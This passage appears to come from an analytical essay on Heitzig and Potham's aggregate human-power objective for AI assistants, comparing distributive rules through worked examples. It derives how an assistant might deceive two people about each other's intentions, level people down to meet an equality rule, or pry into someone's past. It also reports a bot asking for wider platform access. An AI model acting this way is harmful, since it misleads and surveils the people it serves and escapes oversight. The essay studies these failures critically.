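As Heitzig and Potham state it, the axiom excludes nothing, because it applies only when every goal of every person is subject to delay. Under the coverage condition, each person has already attained at least one possible goal, which nothing can delay, so no two states ever meet the axiom's condition. Taken literally, the first six axioms therefore still permit the smoothed headcount.

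One can repair this by requiring directly that the ranking stay the same when everyone loses the same number of bits. The rest of the proof then works, but the repaired axiom has less to do with delay. Suppose Ana has two possible goals, being at home, where she is now, and being in town. If a delay halves C for getting to town, her effective number of goals falls from 2 to 1.25, a loss of about 0.7 bits. If Chloe has already attained one goal and has 511 others, she loses two bits from the same delay. So in the model, a general delay does not take the same number of bits from everyone, and the equal subtraction must be justified in some other way.

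### How firmly the rule protects a last bit

By Corollary 4.1 of the 2026 paper, gains to k others who start at one bit can't make up for one person losing their last bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham set ξ at 1 because that is enough to prevent one other person's gains from outweighing the loss of someone's last bit. At higher levels of power, the same setting allows ordinary trade-offs. If Ben can attain 16 goals and loses one, two extra goals for someone else with 16 make up for the loss, as do five for someone with 32.

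ξ has to rise to protect the last bit against larger numbers of people, and the rule then requires the better off to give up more for very small gains to the worse off. The last column of the table shows how far Chloe could fall from 9 bits to raise Ana from 2 bits to 2.01 without the rule counting the change as worse.

| ξ | Others whose gains can't outweigh one person's last bit | Chloe's remaining bits |
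|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.09 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.09 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.87 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2.39 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2.15 |
| 33 | about 8.6 billion | 2.07 |

Protecting a person's last choice against everyone on Earth requires a ξ of about 33. At that value, Ana's gain of a hundredth of a bit would also justify reducing a million people from nine bits to three. No single value of ξ both protects a person's last choice against large populations and lets the better off keep most of their options when Ana would gain almost nothing.

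The protection is also weaker than it sounds when ξ is low. Suppose Ana and Ben have one bit each and ξ = 1. No gain to Ben can justify taking Ana's whole bit, but a large enough gain can justify taking nine tenths of it. If Ana falls to 0.1 bits and Ben rises to four, the sum falls from 1 to about 0.996, so P rises. With ζ = 2, Ana would be left with one outcome she is certain to attain and one she would attain only about 27% of the time.

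A threshold of one bit, with absolute priority below it, would rule out that trade, but it would also protect a hundredth of a bit as firmly as the whole bit. The exponential rule has no special level, so it avoids this problem but can't treat the loss of Ana's only choice as different in kind from the loss of her 32nd option.

Heitzig and Potham appeal to minimal individual rights to defend strong protection for people with the least power, but P fits that idea only loosely. People usually understand a right as a claim to something specific, such as a vote or control over their own body. The last bit of power can be any choice at all, so someone who has lost the vote but can still choose between two brands of washing liquid still has that bit.

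Heitzig and Potham also describe using the measure as a limit, so that an assistant could help its current user as long as aggregate human power doesn't decline in the long run. This would allow more than the condition that nobody else ends up with less. If the three people are in E and each state would be permanent, the limit with ξ = 1 lets the assistant move them to C, because Ben's and Chloe's gains outweigh Ana's loss of one of her two bits. To guarantee Ana two bits, a designer also has to set a floor for each person.

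### Why every additional person lowers P

Under this formula, adding a person with any finite amount of power always lowers P, because that person adds a positive term to the sum. Heitzig and Potham do not draw this consequence. If Dana, who has nine bits, joins Ana, Ben and Chloe in state E, P falls from 0.415 to 0.411, although nobody has lost any power. In the terms of population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, the critical level is infinite, because no finite amount of power makes an added person neutral.

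With ξ = 1, n people with x bits each have an aggregate power P of x − log₂ n. A village of 1,000 people who can each attain 1,024 goals therefore has a P of about 0.03. A hermit who is alone in the world and has a single choice between two outcomes has a P of 1, so the hermit's world is better by this measure. A larger ξ reduces this effect but never removes it, because each person still needs 1/ξ more bits to keep P the same when the population doubles.

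This follows from P4. If an all-powerful person contributes zero, everyone with less power must contribute less than zero. Heitzig and Potham suggest reading P as negative disempowerment, and total disempowerment can only grow as more people lack power.

How an assistant would act on this depends on whom the sum includes:

- If it counts people only while they are alive, every birth lowers P and every death raises it, apart from effects on others.
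- If it follows a fixed list of people alive at the start, it gives no weight to the power of those born later.
- If it also lists future people and gives them zero bits until they are born, a birth counts as much as giving options to someone who had none.

The models in both papers use a fixed set of people. In one example from the 2025 paper, a person can take a pill that causes a permanent coma. Heitzig and Potham keep the comatose person in the sum with zero bits, so the robot has a strong reason to withhold the pill. This is a sensible way to treat a coma, but it doesn't settle how to treat births. In the 2026 paper, they leave that question open and say only that problems of population ethics, and of who counts as human, are likely to arise in very large settings.

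Someone who likes the rule's inequality aversion but not this consequence could drop P4, rely on Pigou–Dalton and average the terms instead of adding them. This gives the same ranking as P when the number of people is fixed, and adding someone at the same level as everyone else leaves the average unchanged. But under averaging, adding a person with eight bits to a population where everyone has nine makes the outcome worse, even if that person has an excellent life.

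### Proofs, toy models and a small grid

Most of the support for the objective is mathematical. The 2026 paper contains proofs about the formulas and four formal results about how many options a robot offers, how often it asks for confirmation, whether it makes commitments, and whether it leaves its pause and destroy buttons working. Each of the four results involves only one person. The paper's claim about splitting resources between two people is a conjecture.

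The 2025 paper also reports an experiment with one robot and one simulated human in a small grid. A locked door blocked the human's way to a goal that the robot didn't know. Heitzig and Potham counted every open square as a possible goal. They first had the system learn how the human would pursue each goal, then trained the robot to increase the human's power, with ξ = 1 and ζ = 2. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

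This shows that the objective can produce helpful behavior without information about what the person wants, at least in a grid where opening a door is clearly the most useful action. It shows nothing about distribution, because with one person the sum has only one term, and every positive value of ξ ranks the states at a given moment in the same way. The robot never had to choose between people or avoid trapping a bystander by moving a box.

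A limited search found no later experiment with several people and no published critique of the axioms. The only further trial it found is an informal one that Heitzig describes in an online comment. It involves a bot that runs on the language model Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions to increase human empowerment but not to maximize it. The bot concluded that it could do little for humans while it talked only to other bots on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and asked him for an account on X. Heitzig isn't convinced that it acts on its stated purpose, and reports that it often tells people it is trying to maximize human empowerment. Because the bot follows written instructions rather than computing P, the trial is evidence about how well language models keep to an instruction, not about how the formula would divide power between people.

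## How an assistant would behave under each rule

A small example lets us compare Heitzig and Potham's rule with the others by hand. An assistant has 12 units of help to divide between Dana and Emil, who both start with zero bits of power. Dana gains one bit per unit. Emil is disabled and gains half a bit per unit, perhaps because much of the software the assistant sets up works badly with his screen reader. If Dana ends up with x bits and Emil with y, she has used x units and he has used 2y, so x + 2y = 12.

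| Rule | Units for Dana and Emil | Bits for Dana and Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 12 and 0 | 12 and 0 |
| Strict equality | 4 and 8 | 4 and 4 |
| Leximin | 4 and 8 | 4 and 4 |
| Priority view with ξ = 1 | 4.67 and 7.33 | 4.67 and 3.67 |
| Headcount, threshold of 5 bits | At least 5 for Dana or at least 10 for Emil | One of them has 5 or more |
| Total shortfall, threshold of 5 bits | 5 and 7 | 5 and 3.5 |
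| Squared shortfall, threshold of 5 bits | 4.4 and 7.6 | 4.4 and 3.8 |
| Any of these three, threshold of 3 bits | At least 3 and at least 6 | At least 3 each |
| Luck egalitarianism, lower rate unchosen | 4 and 8 | 4 and 4 |
| Luck egalitarianism, lower rate chosen | 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 |

Strict equality alone does not produce this result, because leaving both people at zero is just as equal. The result in the table also depends on a second principle, that the assistant prefers more power to less when the gap is the same.

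With a threshold of five bits, Dana needs five units to have enough and Emil needs ten, so the assistant can bring only one of them to the threshold. A count of people who have enough ranks these two options equally. It also ranks (5, 3.5) no higher than (5, 0), because the seven units left after helping Dana can't bring Emil to the threshold. Under total shortfall, the assistant helps Dana first, since a unit reduces her shortfall by one bit and Emil's by half a bit, and gives Emil the rest once she has enough. With a threshold of three bits, both people have enough after nine units. The assistant could then give the remaining three units to Dana, to Emil or to nobody, and no sufficiency formula ranks one of these choices above another.

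Luck egalitarians regard Emil's disability as bad luck and think he should have as much power as Dana. If he weren't disabled and gained less only because he turned down a short course on using the software, he would have a claim to the same help as Dana, but not to the same power. If the course would have raised his rate only to three quarters of a bit, he would be responsible for only part of the difference, and the just split would give Dana about 5.14 bits and Emil about 3.43.

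### Why the priority view leaves a gap

The priority view selects the split with the lowest value of 2^(−ξx) + 2^(−ξy). The calculation has four steps:

1. A small gain for Dana has a weight proportional to 2^(−ξx), and each unit gives her a full bit. A unit gives Emil half a bit, with a weight proportional to 2^(−ξy).
2. At the best split, a little more help is worth the same whoever gets it, so 2^(−ξx) = ½ × 2^(−ξy).
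3. Taking base-2 logarithms gives −ξx = −1 − ξy, so x − y = 1/ξ.
4. Putting x = y + 1/ξ into x + 2y = 12 gives y = 4 − 1/(3ξ) and x = 4 + 2/(3ξ).

With ξ = 1, Emil has 3.67 bits and Dana has 4.67, as in the table. This one-bit gap means that Dana can attain twice as many goals as Emil. With ξ = 2, Emil has 3.83 bits and Dana has 4.33. Neither gap depends on the 12, so once both people are getting some help, more help never brings them closer.

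With ξ = 1, the first unit goes to Dana, because both start from zero and she gains more. A third of any further help goes to Dana and two thirds to Emil. Emil therefore gets nothing if the assistant has only one unit, and they get two each if it has four. With 12 units, they get six each if ξ is ⅓, and Dana gets everything if ξ is 1/12 or less. Whether the priority view gives a disabled person more or less help than others therefore depends partly on how much help is available and partly on ξ.

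### The claim that resources end up equal

Heitzig and Potham expect their objective to split resources equally between two people unless power rises very steeply with resources. They suppose that a person with m units of a resource has f(m) bits of power. They find a linear f plausible if the resource is money that people can use to pay others to make independent choices in their favor.

In the supplement to their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive the equal split for any f that is linear or concave, because 2^(−ξf(m)) is then convex in m and the sum of two such terms is lowest when each person has half.

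The supplement also gives exceptions. Suppose the assistant has one unit to divide, f(m) = m² and ξ = 1. The sum, which the assistant minimizes, is about 1.68 if both people get half and 1.5 if one person gets everything, so the assistant gives everything to one person. Adding 0.1 log m to the function makes having nothing disastrous, and the best split then gives one person about 14% and the other the rest. A larger ξ makes the split more equal. With f(m) = m², the assistant divides the unit evenly once ξ is above about 3.5.

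A more concrete model describes a world with many yes-or-no features. Somebody controls each feature and sets it by flipping a coin, unless a person uses one unit to choose the setting. Each goal requires certain features to have particular values, so a person with m units can settle m of them and leaves the rest to chance. In this model f is neither concave nor convex, but Heitzig and Potham say that an equal split can still be proved for an even number of units. Their 2026 paper presents the general claim as a hypothesis without formal analysis.

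All of these results use the same f for both people. If Dana's f is m and Emil's is m/2, the best split is unequal, even though both functions are linear. With six units each, Dana would have six bits and Emil three. With ξ = 1, a little more help would have a weight of 2^(−6), or 1/64, for Dana and ½ × 2^(−3), or 1/16, for Emil, so moving help from her to him improves the score. The proof that an equal split is best relies on symmetry, meaning that the score stays the same if the two people swap shares. Symmetry fails when they gain at different rates.

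The assistant can act on the difference only if its model of the world includes Emil's actual rate. If the model uses the same rate for everyone, the assistant will give each person six units and predict six bits for both, but Emil will get only three.

Heitzig and Potham also want the assistant to choose higher-scoring actions with higher probability, rather than always choosing the highest-scoring one, because their measure may miss important aspects of power. A parameter β controls how strongly it prefers higher-scoring actions. Suppose that β is 5, as in their grid experiment, and that ξ, η and ρ are all 1. In a one-step choice, the assistant would choose the priority split about 1.3 times as often as (4, 4), 2.4 times as often as (6, 3), and more than 40,000 times as often as (12, 0). It would almost never neglect Emil completely, but it would often miss the exact optimum.

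### Cheap ways to satisfy a rule

The splits so far are derived from the rules and the assumed rates. There are few observations of what an optimizer does with such rules. In the grid experiments, Yang and colleagues observed assistants that maximized either one person's power or the sum of two people's. The evidence for strict equality comes from classifiers, which are programs that sort people or things into categories.

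Suppose Dana has five bits and Emil has four. Closing the gap by helping Emil takes two units of help, while canceling something Dana relies on may take none. An assistant that minimizes the gap and saves effort where it can will choose to cancel, even though this is leveling down. This result is derived, but Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) observed something similar in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, where they ran examples from two popular toolkits for making classifiers fairer, Fairlearn and IBM AI Fairness 360. They used Fairlearn to enforce three kinds of equality between men and women, and each time the classifier performed better for the disadvantaged group and worse for the other. An IBM example on credit data had the same result.

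Equality can hold at any level, so an equality rule can be met by making some people worse off. Suppose a cancer-screening program has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients, where recall is the share of future cancers that the program catches. A hospital might require equal recall, and the developer then chooses the most accurate program that meets the requirement. Changing the program's least confident predictions reduces accuracy least, and both groups have such predictions. So the developer's choice reclassifies some Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers, and some white patients as low risk, which misses more. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that the second change does nothing for Black patients. They add that developers usually report only the gap between groups, so nobody sees that one group has become worse off. Anyone overseeing an assistant with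 an equality rule would need to see each person's level of capability as well as the gaps between people.

Leximin has a different weakness. Suppose that Emil's disability is more severe and he gains only a hundredth of a bit per unit. The assistant would then give him 11.88 of the 12 units, and both people would end up with about 0.12 bits. The less he gains from each unit, the closer his share gets to all 12. With ξ = 1, the priority view would give him 5.3 units, leaving him with 0.05 bits and Dana with 6.7. That is still a lot of help for a tiny gain, but the priority view would give Emil nothing if he gained less than 1/4,096 of a bit per unit. In *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, Chen and Hooker (2020) start from the idea that people in the greatest need should have some priority, "but not at unlimited cost". One of their examples is expensive treatment for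 a few gravely ill patients, which can use up money for preventive care that would spare thousands of people less serious diseases.

A capable assistant might also raise the rate at which Emil gains from help. Suppose that in the original case, spending two units on making the software work with his screen reader would raise his rate to Dana's. The other ten units, split equally, would then give them five bits each. Leximin and the priority view would both rank this above any split in the table, as would all three sufficiency formulas with a threshold of five bits. The plain sum would still give everything to Dana, since 12 bits is more than ten. That a real assistant would find this solution is a conjecture, and it would do so only if its model included the reason for Emil's low rate.

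Under a headcount, the assistant would help the people who need the fewest resources to reach the threshold. Suppose it has 500 units, the threshold is five bits, and there are 100 people like Dana and 100 like Emil. It would bring everyone like Dana to five bits and leave everyone like Emil at zero. Minimizing total shortfall would give the same result here. Minimizing squared shortfall would give three bits to each person like Dana and one to each person like Emil. A headcount might also reward small errors in the assistant's model. If the model splits one of a person's 31 goals in two, that person appears to have enough although nothing has changed. This is a conjecture, but Heitzig and Potham also worry that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world.

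An assistant with a luck egalitarian rule has a reason to investigate people's pasts. Whether Emil turned down the course changes his share by two units, so reading his old messages or asking his former teachers would be useful to the assistant. Emil and Dana also have a stake in the verdict, because Emil ends up with one more bit if the assistant finds him blameless, and Dana ends up with two more if it finds him at fault. These incentives are derived, but how far an assistant would go to collect evidence is conjecture.

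The priority view can lead an assistant to take power away from people. If Dana had already used the 12 units and the assistant could recover them, it would take back 7.33 and give them to Emil. The rule doesn't distinguish between withholding something from Dana and taking away what she already has. Heitzig and Potham list such redistribution among the possible effects of their objective, but they aren't sure it is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases aggregate human power.

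The choice of rule doesn't prevent every kind of bad behavior. In an example by Heitzig and Potham, two people each want to reach a goal and must choose whether to yield or insist. If both yield, each has a ¾ chance of success. If only one yields, that person has a ⅓ chance and the other is certain to succeed. If both insist, each has a ⅙ chance. Someone who expects the other person to insist is therefore better off yielding. An assistant that can influence their beliefs will falsely convince each person that the other will insist, so that both yield. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this lowers the priority sum from 10, its value when one person yields and both know it, to about 3.6.

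The plain sum, strict equality and leximin would all favor the same deception, because it raises the total, closes the gap between the two people and makes the worse-off person better off. The example was derived for two perfectly rational people, and nobody has observed this behavior in a trained assistant. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the assistant for differences between what people believe about one another and what they actually do.

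### A floor as a constraint

A designer can also use power as a limit on an assistant with another goal. Heitzig and Potham warn that their limit on long-term aggregate power may leave the assistant with a problem with no solution.

That limit also doesn't protect each person separately, as an individual floor would. If everyone must have at least three bits, an assistant that works for Dana must spend six units on Emil and can spend the other six on her.

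With 12 units, the assistant can meet a floor of up to four bits for both people. A floor of five would take 15 units, so no action would satisfy the constraint. If the program then stops, both people stay at zero. If it instead gets as close to the floor as possible, the designer has to define "close". Minimizing total shortfall gives (5, 3.5), minimizing squared shortfall gives (4.4, 3.8), and leximin gives (4, 4). The designer therefore still has to choose a distributive rule for cases where there isn't enough help to meet the floor.

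A floor can also become impossible to keep. A floor of four bits uses all 12 units, so the assistant couldn't maintain it if it lost one unit or had to help a third person. If every action might leave someone below the floor, the rule permits none of them unless the designer accepts a small probability of failure. The same person may then bear that risk every time. Like leximin, a strict floor can use most of the units for a small gain to one person. If Emil gains a hundredth of a bit per unit, keeping him at a tenth of a bit takes ten of the 12 units.

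Mittelstadt and colleagues propose floors for classifiers, called "minimum rate constraints". A hospital could require a screening program to catch at least a certain share of cancers in every group, instead of the same share in each. The hospital would then have no reason to make the program worse for anyone. A floor on power may be impossible to meet, but a floor on recall alone never is, because a program can catch every cancer by flagging every patient, though this causes many false alarms.

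### Floors with priority above them

Combining a floor with the priority view determines how the assistant distributes any help left over once the floor is met. A floor of three bits with ξ = 1 gives (4.67, 3.67) again, because that result already puts both people above the floor. The floor makes a difference when priority is weak. With ξ = ¼, the priority view alone would give (6.67, 2.67), and the floor changes this to (6, 3). Combining the floor with the plain sum also gives (6, 3), and most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's student groups chose a rule of that kind. If the floor can't be met, the designer can have the assistant fall back on the priority view. A floor of five bits would then lead to (4.67, 3.67) instead of no help at all.

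With a floor of one bit per person, a designer also doesn't need a ξ of about 33 to protect a person's last bit against everyone on Earth. ξ can stay at 1, and the better off keep more of their options once everyone has that bit. The floor still has the faults of any threshold with absolute priority, so the case for it is strongest when it is low and easy to maintain.

Researchers who plan things like hospital budgets and disaster relief have developed other mixed rules. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) traces two of them to Williams and Cookson, who proposed them in 2000 for the two-person case. Both rules use a gap Δ to switch between the plain sum and maximin. The survey *Operational Research* (2023) describes one as using the plain sum until inequality becomes unacceptable, then maximin. The other gives priority to the worse-off person until others would lose too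 much. According to *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, this second rule becomes the plain sum when Δ is zero and maximin when Δ is infinite.

One way to write the second rule is to score a split as twice the lower level plus Δ if the gap is at most Δ, and as the sum of the two levels otherwise. The first rule swaps the two formulas. The table shows the bits Dana and Emil would have.

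| Δ in bits | Plain sum until the gap is too large | Priority to the worse off until it costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.67 and 3.67 | 12 and 0 |
| 3 | 6 and 3 | 12 and 0 |
| 5 | 7.33 and 2.33 | 4 and 4 |

The rule in the last column limits how much the assistant gives to someone who gains little, but its allocations change abruptly: as Δ passes four bits, Emil goes from zero units to eight. Under the other rule, allocations change gradually but aren't limited in the same way. If Emil gained a hundredth of a bit per unit and Δ were one bit, he would get about 10.9 of the 12 units.

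Chen and Hooker point out that in larger groups, when maximin is part of the rule, the levels of disadvantaged people other than the worst off may not affect the score. They replace maximin with leximin so that these people count too, which means solving a series of optimization problems instead of one. For a health budget and a plan for locating emergency shelters, this took between a fraction of a second and 18 seconds of computer time for each value of Δ. These results show that such rules are practical for planning problems in which the benefits are known, but they don't show that an assistant could apply the rules while also estimating everyone's power.

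Chen and Hooker prefer Δ to the parameter of the Atkinson functions because Δ is in the same unit as the thing being distributed, so people can discuss whether a given gap is acceptable. The example with Dana and Emil gives ξ a similar meaning. When one person gains twice as much from help as another, that person stays ahead by 1/ξ bits under the priority view. A designer who would accept a gap of half a bit should therefore set ξ to 2.
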